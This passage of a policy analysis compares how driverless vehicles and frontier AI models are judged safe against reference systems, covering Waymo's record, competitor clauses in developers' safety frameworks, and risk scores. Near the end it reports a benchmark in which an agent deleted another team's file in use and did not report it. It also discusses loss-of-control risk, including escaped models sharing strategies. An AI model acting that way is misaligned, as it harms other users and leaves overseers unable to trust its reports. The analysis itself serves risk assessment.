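Less severe accidents are one substitute for fatal ones, because they are more frequent. To show that it meets the French limit of 115 non-fatal injury accidents per billion kilometres in urban public transport, a fleet needs to drive about 26 million kilometres without one, a twentieth of the distance needed for fatal accidents. But the method assumes that deaths fall in proportion to injuries. In the French figures, urban public transport has about 20 non-fatal injury accidents for each fatal one, while motorways have about 60 after correction for under-reporting. If the ratio varies this much between types of traffic, replacing human drivers with software could change it too. Software that prevents thousands of low-speed collisions but fails once at high speed could have a low injury rate and still have a high death rate.

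Near-misses are more common still, but they are weaker evidence. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) summarises 80 responses to a British call for evidence. Several respondents wanted mandatory reporting of near-misses. Some asked the government to define "near-miss" first, and others doubted that the vehicles would detect every one.

Scenario tests require less driving because they put the vehicle directly into a dangerous situation. Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars once every 100,000 kilometres. If the vehicle completes 3,000 independent tests of this scenario without a collision, its failure rate is at most about 1 in 1,000, with 95 per cent confidence. On the road, that would mean hitting a child in this scenario at most about once every 100 million kilometres. Showing this by ordinary driving would take about 300 million kilometres without such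 a collision. The method depends on knowing how often the scenario occurs and on testing it under realistic conditions, including rain, parked vans and children of different heights.

It also depends on a complete list of scenarios. STRMTG wants projects to build the list by combining road layouts, conditions and mishaps as systematically as possible, so that they are less likely to miss a critical scenario. Nobody can prove that such a list is complete, and the same is true of a tram builder's list of differences.

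Simulation lets developers run thousands of tests at low cost, but the results are reliable only if the simulated sensors and people behave like real ones. If every simulated pedestrian steps back when the vehicle brakes late, the results will make the vehicle look safer than it is, and running more simulations will make them more precise without correcting the error. Some respondents to the British call for evidence recommended virtual tests first, then a closed track, then public roads. That order lets engineers check the simulation against reality before they rely on it.

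Other respondents thought that approval should depend on good design, testing and safety engineering, and that statistical comparison should follow as data accumulate. This is probably the most honest way to use the statistics, as long as the regulator can restrict or stop a fleet with poor results.

### What Waymo's record shows

The best-known comparison between a driverless fleet and human drivers comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on Britain's safety standard, cites Waymo's peer-reviewed research on 56.7 million driverless miles (91 million kilometres) up to January 2025. Waymo's researchers compared its record with human benchmarks for the same types of vehicle and road in the same places, and found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries. There were 92 per cent fewer injury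 crashes involving pedestrians, and 82 per cent fewer for both cyclists and motorcyclists.

A study of insurance claims had a similar result. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's vehicles had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than the overall driving population. Claims are a useful check because they do not depend on whether the police recorded a crash. However, the study also used data Waymo provided.

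These differences are large, and reporting errors are unlikely to explain them all. The Department for Transport concludes that current deployments are, on average, doing better than an average human driver. It adds that the findings concern one operator and may not hold for others or for British roads. The findings are also old for a technology that changes this fast, and Waymo has driven many more miles since. British respondents pointed out that human crash statistics seldom describe the conditions in which an automated vehicle operates. Matching the benchmark to the same streets partly addresses this, but it cannot fully allow for differences in weather, time of day or the kind of trip.

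The mileage is still far too small to compare death rates. Even with no fatal crashes, 91 million kilometres would show only that the rate is below about 33 per billion kilometres, and that upper limit is higher than the rate recorded for French urban public transport before any correction.

Waymo's 85 per cent reduction in serious injuries appears to meet the French factor of 0.2, but only narrowly, since it leaves 15 per cent of the human rate and the factor allows 20 per cent. Even if the human rate were known exactly, a fleet at 15 per cent would need to have about 35 serious-injury crashes before an analyst could show with 95 per cent confidence that its true rate is below 20 per cent, and a fleet this safe will take a long time to have that many.

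### The careful driver in British and UN rules

Waymo's benchmark was actual driving on the road, including by people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. British law sets a higher target. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government has to write a statement of safety principles and use it when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer than they would be without automated vehicles.

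The second aim has no counterpart in the French rule. It concerns the roads as a whole, so a regulator could count the benefit when an automated taxi replaces a worse driver, whereas French projects may not claim gains from travellers who switch to them.

The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform in England and Wales and in Scotland, had considered three standards:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver;
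- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault;
- safer overall than the average human driver.

All respondents wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed on how much safer. In the 2025 call for evidence, some called equivalence with careful and competent drivers unambitious given what the vehicles can do, and several pointed out that rail and aviation face stricter scrutiny. In the June 2026 consultation, the Department for Transport still proposed that standard. It argued that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and that a higher one would delay the safety benefits and go beyond international rules.

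The international rules are a draft UN regulation on automated driving systems. In June 2026, the department expected it to take effect in early 2027 if adopted. The draft requires safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". This is close to the wording of GALE, with an imagined driver as the reference system. Manufacturers would also need a safety management system, a structured safety case, an evaluation of their test methods and in-service monitoring.

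Nobody keeps accident statistics for careful and competent drivers. In Britain, human error contributed to 88 per cent of recorded collisions in 2020. A driver who never made those errors might have about 12 per cent of the average collision rate, but careful people still make mistakes and other drivers run into them, so the rate for careful and competent drivers could be anywhere between 12 per cent of the average and the average itself. France's 0.2 is within that range, though it partly reflects policy goals.

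British officials are approaching the question through behaviour. Most respondents to the call for evidence, and participants in six public workshops, described careful driving by what the driver does, such as spotting hazards early and adapting to conditions. The agencies responsible for driving tests and vehicle approval have drawn up behavioural competencies for automated vehicles on this basis. Behaviour is easier to examine before launch than a death rate, but good behaviour does not guarantee safety. A car that signals, yields and keeps its distance perfectly might still brake so unexpectedly that other drivers keep hitting it from behind.

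### One vehicle, several verdicts

Whether a fleet passes can depend on which drivers it is compared with. In this invented city, average drivers have 400 injury accidents per billion kilometres, and careful drivers are assumed to have 60 per cent as many.

| Reference | Limit | Fleet A (280) | Fleet B (200) | Fleet C (60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 400 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Careful driver | 240 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
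| Average driver × 0.2 | 80 | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Fleet A would prevent 120 injury accidents for every billion kilometres it took over from average drivers, yet it fails two of the three tests. A regulator who rejects it gives up that benefit in the hope of getting something like fleet C. That is reasonable if fleet C already exists or soon will. If not, a strict reference keeps average drivers on the road for longer, even though they are less safe than fleet A. But a regulator who accepts the average driver as the reference allows a machine to take over from sober, attentive people who drive better than it does.

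A manufacturer that sells in several countries will find less agreement than the shared phrase "competent and careful" suggests. France has attached numbers to it, whereas the British proposal defines no accident rate. As with trams, the same method can also give different limits in different countries. An automated bus with 8 fatal accidents per billion kilometres would be well below the French urban record of 28.4 but above the corrected target of 5.68, so it would fail. In a country where buses have 20 and regulators put careful driving at half the average, the limit would be 10 and the same bus would pass.

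UN approval would not remove these differences. The British government plans to authorise vehicles separately after type approval, and France requires a demonstration for the complete system on its actual route. The manufacturer can reuse most of its tests and its safety case in both countries. They will be more useful if it reports crash rates by road type and severity, separately from any claim about which drivers the system outperforms. Each regulator can then compare the same rates with its own reference.

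## May a frontier AI model be judged against a competitor's model?

A developer can learn from comparing its model with a competitor's, but the comparison is usually a poor reason to weaken safeguards. In 2025 some developers' policies allowed them to lower their own protection if a rival released an equally capable model with weaker protection. This resembles GALE, because it accepts a risk by comparison. But such a clause takes effect because the rival's model is unsafe, whereas French regulators accept a reference system for its safety.

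### Marginal risk and its baselines

In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider it generally sensible to assess a model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to a baseline. But the result depends on the baseline. In an example with invented figures, 1,000 unskilled attackers each try to break into a company's network, and 72 succeed with the help of a new model. The developer will release the model only if it adds at most 10 successful attacks.

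| Baseline | Successes under the baseline | Added by the new model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | 52 | Reject |
| Best models of 2023 | 30 | 42 | Reject |
| Developer's previous model | 60 | 12 | Reject |
| Competitor's current model | 70 | 2 | Accept |
| A human expert helping each attacker | 90 | −18 | Accept |

The model is equally dangerous in every row. The human baseline is the most lenient here. It is a misleading measure of total harm because few criminals can hire an expert, but a model can help all 1,000 at once.

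Alaga and Chen's workshop paper *Marginal Risk Relative to What?* (2025) distinguishes such baselines, and Williams and colleagues cite it for the option of comparing a model with those of an earlier date. A fixed date prevents small increases in risk from compounding, as a fixed reference line does for trams. But the comparison becomes unrealistic with time, since attackers in 2026 are not limited to the tools of 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) nevertheless uses 2023 in one of its capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. This threshold, for novel chemical and biological weapons, depends on whether a well-resourced team could use the model to replace world-leading specialists whom the team would otherwise have to recruit, for example in a world with only the best models of 2023.

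### Competitor clauses in safety frameworks

Williams and colleagues found that thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and that at least six of these referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

| Developer | Position in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | May lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent measures |
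| OpenAI | May adjust its safeguards if another developer's model has High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | May adjust security levels if a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | Treats a model as critical only if a threat scenario would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | Considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
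| Amazon | Asks whether a model gives material help beyond public research and existing tools |

The entries differ in strength. Anthropic and OpenAI described a procedure for lowering safeguards, while Amazon did not name other models, though its phrase "existing tools" might include them. Google DeepMind went further in February 2025, writing that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September.

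Suppose two companies release models that could each help a terrorist carry out the same attack. On a literal reading of Meta's test, neither model would be critical, because the attack could still occur if either one were withheld, even though withholding both would make it impossible. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have changed

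Anthropic's policy has changed the most. The first version, in 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. The broader clause in the table dates from October 2024. Anthropic dropped that clause when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and it is still absent from version 3.4, which took effect in July.

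The rewrite also removed much of the commitment to which the clause had been an exception. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. For example, it promises to maintain or improve its present protections against the misuse of models for known chemical and biological weapons, whatever other developers do.

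If Anthropic finds that the risk from AI across the industry is high, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that it adds little to that risk, its risk report must now compare its models and safeguards with those of relevant competitors. The company must also explain how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, as well as from the CEO and the officer responsible for the policy.

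This improves openness and internal control. But the new policy makes a competitor's behaviour part of the ordinary argument for going ahead, whereas the old clause treated it as a reason to depart from a rule.

The policy also has commitments in the opposite direction. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with comparably advanced models can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying its own work if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay its work.

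OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework to a new model and linked to the April 2025 announcement.

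OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is tied more closely to legal requirements and does not replace the first. The company is also working on rules for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about the risk from a system. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes them as an aspiration for the company's training runs. In such a case, a competitor's weak safeguards could not serve as evidence that OpenAI's own model is under control.

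### The argument for matching a weaker rival

The developers argue that once an equally capable but less protected model is available, a criminal whom one company refuses can use that model instead, so the company's stricter safeguards do little to reduce total risk. Those safeguards still take staff time and may block legitimate users such as security researchers. In statements quoted by Williams and colleagues, Anthropic called the added risk from lowering its safeguards "small", and OpenAI wrote that a rival's release could limit how much its own safeguards reduce risk.

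Competition may be another motive, although none of the frameworks gives it as one. Williams and colleagues point out that competition can also encourage safety, because a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff.

Anthropic now argues more broadly that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research. The company wrote in July 2026 that this situation had not yet arisen. The argument supports continuing to develop models more than it supports cutting any particular safeguard, since a company can keep developing models and still refuse to help with weapons.

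Biologists sometimes reason in a similar way. If several laboratories already study a virus, one more may add little risk, whereas work on a new pathogen adds a new danger. But those laboratories are under strict outside supervision, as Williams and colleagues note, and frontier developers are supervised less strictly.

### What a developer can know about its rival

To use the argument, a developer has to establish that the rival's model has passed the capability threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise total risk. Williams and colleagues find that the frameworks did not explain how companies would carry out these steps.

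Developers struggle to measure even their own models' capabilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections, it had not yet determined whether the model had definitely passed the threshold that required them. A company assessing a rival's model may have only press releases, published test scores and its own experiments. If it overestimates that model, it will conclude that a dangerous capability is already available when it is not.

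Safeguards are even harder to compare, because many are invisible from outside. A rival might monitor accounts, screen customers or alert the police without announcing it. Suppose researchers at one company get a harmful answer from a competitor's model on their third attempt. They may conclude that its safeguards are weak, even if the competitor's staff flagged the account after the second attempt and would have banned a real criminal within the hour. They also have a motive to reach that conclusion, because it would save their company money.

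Companies could reduce these errors by testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. But Anthropic concedes in its current policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether its commitments about competitors apply. Those commitments mostly require more safety. A company should need stronger evidence about competitors to justify less safety.

### Why total risk can still rise

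Even with perfect information about the rival, the argument holds only if every attacker would find the rival's model and could use it just as well. Suppose 100 people want to commit a serious crime, and each has a 10 per cent chance of success with an unprotected model and a 1 per cent chance without one. If all 100 know about the rival's unprotected model, 10 are expected to succeed whether or not the developer keeps its own safeguards.

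Now suppose that only 60 know about the rival, and the other 40 know only the developer's more famous model. While that model is protected, the expected number of successes is

60 × 0.10 + 40 × 0.01 = 6.4.

If the developer lowers its safeguards, the number rises to 10, an increase of more than half. Williams and colleagues question whether attackers will always know of the riskier model. They expect switching to be easy in most cases, but a model that users must install and run themselves can be much harder to use than a website.

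Attackers can also combine models. Suppose an attacker must succeed at both stages of a crime. The rival's model gives an 80 per cent chance at the first stage and 10 per cent at the second, while the developer's model gives the reverse. With either model alone, the attacker's chance of succeeding at both stages is 0.8 × 0.1 = 8 per cent. Using the better model for each stage raises it to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent. A comparison of overall capability would show the two models as equal and would not reveal this added risk. Williams and colleagues think a second unprotected model would probably give attackers some extra benefit.

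The argument fails for accidents. A person who receives dangerous health advice, or whose delusions a chatbot reinforces, was not looking for the least protected model, so the harm depends on how many people use each one. In this invented example, the developer has ten times as many users as its rival.

| | Users | Serious harms per million users | Serious harms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | 10 million | 5 | 50 |
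| Developer, present safeguards | 100 million | 1 | 100 |
| Developer, safeguards as weak as the rival's | 100 million | 5 | 500 |

The total rises from 150 to 550, although the developer's model is no worse than one already on the market.

The risk of loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human control, also adds up across models. If each of two models independently has a 1 per cent chance of causing such an event, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99² ≈ 2 per cent. With five models, it is about 5 per cent. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might exchange code or strategies, which would raise the combined risk above these figures. The competitor argument is therefore strongest for deliberate misuse by well-informed people, and very weak for accidents and loss of control.

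### Whether the developers' conditions are enough

OpenAI did not give itself an unconditional right to follow a rival down. Under the April 2025 framework, it must:

- rigorously confirm that the other developer has created the situation the clause describes;
- assess that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- acknowledge the change publicly;
- keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support this claim.

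Anthropic's former clause required less. It obliged the company to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in urging the US government to regulate.

Public notice is useful because outsiders can challenge the decision, though they can do little if the evidence about the rival is confidential. If every developer followed the duty to stay more protective, two companies could not take turns undercutting each other, because the least protective company could never use a competitor to justify lowering its safeguards. But all the others could still lower theirs to just above that company's level. In the table of accidents, the larger developer could allow 4 harms per million users, stay more protective than its rival, and triple the total from 150 to 450.

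The condition on overall risk would forbid that, so it matters most. It is also the hardest to apply, because the framework's clause does not specify what counts as a meaningful increase. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that companies and regulators state such limits in advance. For example, one limit might be that the chance of criminals causing a given amount of damage with an AI system must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. The paper considers estimates of AI risk too unreliable to decide a case alone, so it would use these limits mainly to help set capability thresholds. Even a limit on the increase needs a baseline, and the original problem would return if a developer chose its competitor's model as that baseline.

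Williams and colleagues expect that, without a regulator, standards will erode in one of two ways. A single company could abandon a norm and others could quickly follow, or many companies could lower their standards in small steps that each look harmless. Repeated small steps also cause problems in chains of medical devices. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of the same "risk creep".

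Companies also face a legal risk, because one that recognised a danger, protected against it and then weakened the protection can hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues compare such a company to one of five asbestos mines where a worker was exposed. If exposure at any two of the mines could have made the worker ill, no single mine made the difference, yet some courts would hold all five liable.

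### The EU rule on "similarly safe or safer" models

Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code lets them do less assessment of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model. The comparison covers one systemic risk at a time, such as help with biological weapons.

The reference model must meet three conditions:

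- it was on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out in July 2025, or it has gone through the Code's full assessment, with its risks found acceptable and a report sent to the EU's AI Office;
- the developer has enough insight into its capabilities, design and safeguards, which the Code presumes for the developer's own models and for models on which it has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the parameters;
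- there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The developer then has to show that the new model introduces no materially different scenario for harm and scores at most negligibly higher on relevant capability tests. There must also be no known difference in design, behaviour, use or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk. If information about the reference model is uncertain, the developer has to add a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues find that frontier developers often leave out the safety margins that regulatory documents require, so outsiders should check for these in particular.

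A model that qualifies can skip independent external evaluation of the risk in question. The developer still has to identify the risk and run tests itself. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer must find another or do the work it skipped. The American 510(k) route long lacked such a rule for recalled devices.

Suppose a company releases a smaller, cheaper version of a model that has passed the full assessment. The small version scores lower on every relevant test and has the same safeguards. A second outside evaluation would probably add little, and the evaluators could spend their time on a more capable model. If the company also gave the small version new tools, such as the ability to run code unattended, it would have to rule out an increase in risk from those tools before claiming the exemption.

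Admitting older models without a full assessment resembles the American rule for medical devices sold before 1976. It is less worrying here, because a new model qualifies only if it is no more capable than the old one, and models from before July 2025 are far behind the frontier.

A competitor clause is almost the reverse of the Code's rule, because it lets a developer reduce protection when a rival has weak safeguards. The Code's rule reduces only checking, and it requires a reference model with acceptable risk. A developer also seldom knows enough about a rival's closed model to use it as a reference under the Code.

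Williams and colleagues find it unclear whether the EU's rules allow competitor comparisons elsewhere. For security against model theft, the Code appears to allow comparisons with open models. That exception makes sense, because a thief gains little by stealing a model less capable than one anyone can download.

### Open-weight models as a baseline

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Any developer can test a rival's open-weight model to measure its capabilities and find out how easily its safeguards can be removed, which eliminates part of the uncertainty about the rival. The release is also permanent, because nobody can recall downloaded weights. A company that uses an unprotected closed model as its comparison has to consider that the rival may fix it next week.

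Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, apply marginal risk to decisions about releasing these models. The framework, published in November 2026, comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation working on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer. If an open model only repeats what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere, they consider its added risk minimal. They scale the scrutiny to the most capable closed models:

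- an open model that exceeds them needs the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring;
- one that equals them needs standardised evaluation and shared safety guidance;
- one well below them needs only lighter measures.

The middle category deserves more caution than this scale suggests. A closed model may be able to help with an attack but refuse to do so, with monitoring and account bans as a second barrier. An open model of equal ability has no such barrier once users remove its refusals, so it can still greatly increase what criminals can obtain.

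Tse and colleagues propose most of the correction themselves. They want developers to test what a well-resourced attacker could get from a model after retraining it, and to set lower capability thresholds for open models than for closed ones. They also require new tests after material changes, such as new tools, and periodic reviews of whether small increases over successive releases have added up. If developers follow all of this, they use the comparison with closed models to decide how much checking a release gets, and still use the absolute limits to decide whether it may go ahead.

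### Where the analogy with GALE holds

Williams and colleagues cite GAMAB, the older name for GALE, as evidence that other industries already use marginal risk. The methods are similar, since both judge safety by comparison and both can let it decline in small steps. But they also note that other industries rarely use competitors as the baseline. For example, a regulator would be unlikely to let an airline cut safety measures because another airline had more passenger deaths.

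The French conditions on reference systems would rule out a competitor clause, because a rival with weak safeguards is not a satisfactory reference and a developer seldom fully understands a rival's model. French inspectors must also approve the reference, while frontier developers choose their own comparisons. Under the rules of the art, the French baseline rises as practice improves, but a competitor clause lowers the baseline when one company's practice gets worse. Anthropic's commitment to match better safeguards is closer to the French rule in this respect.

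Another difference is that GALE considers all the risks of one system together, whereas frontier developers, according to Ziosi and colleagues, mostly accept or reject each risk separately and leave the total implicit. OpenAI's clause likewise applies to one capability area at a time. Its "overall risk" is the risk to the world from everyone's models, which tram builders do not have to estimate.

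With that wider total, the competitor argument depends on what people would otherwise do. It assumes that a criminal refused by one model would use another. STRMTG does not allow this kind of reasoning for trams, so builders cannot count the safety gained by travellers who would otherwise have driven.

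## What could frontier AI safety practices be measured against?

A frontier developer could compare its safety practices with risk management standards, numerical limits from aviation and nuclear power, published scores, or the measured behaviour of earlier models. All of these are informative, but none sets the accepted level of safety for a whole system that GALE requires. The French conditions come closest to being met when a new model is a small update of one that has passed a full assessment, and are mostly not met when the new model is much more capable.

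### What researchers have proposed

Ziosi and colleagues mention the principle twice in their 2026 review of open problems in frontier AI risk management. They cite it under its older name, GAMAB, as an example of judging a new system against a baseline, and under the name GALE as an established way to weigh risks together. Their source for GALE is IEC 31010, whose wording omits the French limits on offsetting.

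Safety frameworks, by contrast, mostly judge risks one at a time. Ziosi and colleagues ask what criteria could be used to accept or reject a model's total risk, given that the risks affect one another and some are much harder to measure than others. They also ask whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. They found little research on whether older methods of adding up risks work for frontier AI. They aimed to set an agenda for others and do not propose a GALE test.

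Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, want developers to estimate the total risk to society, including from threats nobody has thought of. They reviewed five frameworks and found that none provided for assigning probabilities to outcomes. Anthropic's policy at the time left out highly persuasive models because the company did not yet understand that capability well enough. The paper responds that poor understanding of a risk is no evidence that it is small.

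They also believe that superintelligence built with today's knowledge would most likely end in disaster, so a comparison between two models would not satisfy them. But their criticism matters even to people who accept such comparisons, because if "overall" safety covers only the risks on a developer's list, a new model could be worse in some other way and still pass.

### Process standards

Process standards for managing risk include ISO 31000, ISO/IEC Guide 51 and, for medical devices, ISO 14971. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., October 2025) compares such standards with the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta.

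The standards were stronger on reasoning. They require an organisation to justify its risk criteria, translate test results into estimates of severity and likelihood, and assess the risk that remains after safeguards. The frameworks often left these steps implicit. A developer might state that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability without explaining why it had chosen that threshold or how much harm a model at that level could cause.

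The frameworks were more specific about AI than the general standards. They named the capabilities to watch for and specified when staff must test for them. Some also provided for stress tests by outsiders, which the standards rarely mention. The standards predate frontier AI, and ISO reviews its standards only every five years.

In their comparison, Ziosi and colleagues recommend that a developer relying on a comparable model in its risk analysis systematically assess how the differences between the two models might affect the risk. This recommendation closely resembles the French approach by differences.

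Guide 51 also ranks safety measures, which helps in comparing companies. Designers should first make the product inherently safe, then add guards, and only then rely on instructions to users. For a language model, this could mean leaving dangerous material out of the training data, then adding filters that block harmful answers, then publishing a usage policy. A company that relied on a usage policy where its peers had working filters would have visibly weaker protection.

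But a company can follow a process standard and still accept a lot of risk. ISO 31000 lets each organisation set its own risk criteria, so a cautious developer and a reckless one could both conform to it. An auditor could confirm that each had followed its process without learning which developer's model was safer.

### Why aviation and nuclear limits do not carry over

Some industries limit risk directly. In American aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

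Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. A threshold might be that a model gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. To turn this into a yearly risk, an analyst also has to know how many people would try and how many would get past the safeguards. Write *N* for the number of attackers a year who turn to the model, *f* for the fraction who get past its safeguards, and *d* for the increase in each successful user's chance of carrying out the attack. The expected number of additional attacks a year is

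*N* × *f* × *d*.

A capability test provides information only about *d*. Suppose *d* is 5 percentage points. With 10 attackers a year and safeguards that fail for 1 per cent of them, the model adds 0.005 attacks a year, or one every 200 years. With 1,000 attackers a year and safeguards that fail for half of them, it adds 25 a year, although it has reached the same capability threshold in both cases.

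Aviation engineers can't check their limit by flying either, since that would take about three billion hours without a failure. Instead, they estimate how often individual parts, such as pumps and sensors, fail and work out which combinations of failures would bring the aircraft down. A language model has no comparable parts with known failure rates. Unlike a crack in a wing, an attacker also adapts when a safeguard works.

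Koessler and colleagues add that a company that needs a low risk estimate to release a model has an incentive to produce one. They consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set limits, as in American aviation, where the FAA decides how often catastrophic failures may occur. They cite American nuclear regulators as a precedent for a more modest use of risk limits, which is to work out which safety measures are adequate rather than relying only on comparing each plant's estimated risk with a limit.

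Some researchers are trying to fill in the missing terms. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method for dividing an attack into steps, estimating how each step would go without AI, and then using test results to estimate how much AI changes it. Researchers have applied the method to nine cyber risks. Loss of control will be harder to analyze this way because there is no relevant historical data.

### Scores of developers

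The most detailed scores come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, in which the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 weighted criteria. Firm commitments earned more than phrases such as "we may consider". One or two researchers drafted the scores, and two others reviewed them all for consistency.

Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. No company reached 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and almost none had a process for discovering new types of risk. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54 per cent, three times the median, which is what a company would score if it adopted the highest-scoring practices found at any company for each criterion.

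The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* covers more than written policy. Seven independent experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. They used public documents, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. The indicators within a domain had no fixed weights, so each expert decided which mattered most. The table shows the five companies that appear in both studies.

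| Developer | Framework score | Overall grade in the index |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C |
| Meta | 21% | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | F |

No company in the index scored above D+ for "existential safety", meaning its preparation for extreme risks from future systems. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received D−, and DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

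The two studies broadly agree on which companies lead, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the index uses SaferAI's indicators and some of SaferAI's evidence for one of its six domains. They disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI's researchers credit Meta with more explicit commitments than Google DeepMind on risk modelling and monitoring after release, while broader assessments also count safety research and model-specific documents.

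Neither study can establish what happens inside a company. SaferAI's researchers note that a company with good unwritten practices would score too low, and one that broke its promises would score too high. They cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a report on a model's properties and tests) despite promising in its framework to share evaluation results. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 per cent. Anthropic's score is out of date because they assessed the version of its policy that preceded the February 2026 rewrite.

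Scores like these are useful for finding missing practices, but they don't define equivalence well. A developer that matched the median framework would score 18 per cent. The peer ceiling is a better target, but no company has followed all of its practices together. The ceiling is also lowest, at 39 per cent, for risk analysis and evaluation, the area a developer would rely on most in a comparison of risk.

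### Equivalent procedures and equivalent risk

French law requires equivalent safety, whereas process standards and framework scores mostly describe procedures. Capability changes from one frontier model to the next, so the same procedures can quickly stop providing the same level of safety.

Suppose a developer releases a model that raises an attacker's chance of success by 1 percentage point. Its safeguards stop 99 per cent of 1,000 attackers a year, so the model adds 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.1 successful attacks a year. The next model raises the chance by 20 percentage points. If the developer repeats every test and uses equally effective safeguards, an auditor will find the same procedures, but the model will add 2 successful attacks a year, twenty times as many.

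To keep the risk level, the developer would have to let through only one attacker in 2,000 instead of one in 100. In general, the fraction that gets through has to fall in proportion to the rise in what the model adds:

*f*(new) ≤ *f*(old) × *d*(old) / *d*(new).

This assumes that the number of attackers stays the same, although a more capable model may attract more of them.

Two developers might also control the same risk by different means, one by leaving dangerous material out of the training data and the other by screening users. A checklist would give them different scores even if equally few attackers succeeded against both. The French rule would in principle accept either method.

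### Measured behaviour

Tests of the models themselves come closer to measuring risk. In December 2026 the AI security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such tests that covers 17 benchmarks and 78 models. The company keeps its test questions private so they do not end up in training data.

One benchmark measures how often agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) cheat on ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report the deletion. Other benchmarks measure how often a single attempt to get around a model's safeguards gets help with chemical or biological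 weapons.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Chemical safeguards broken, per attempt | Biological safeguards broken, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |

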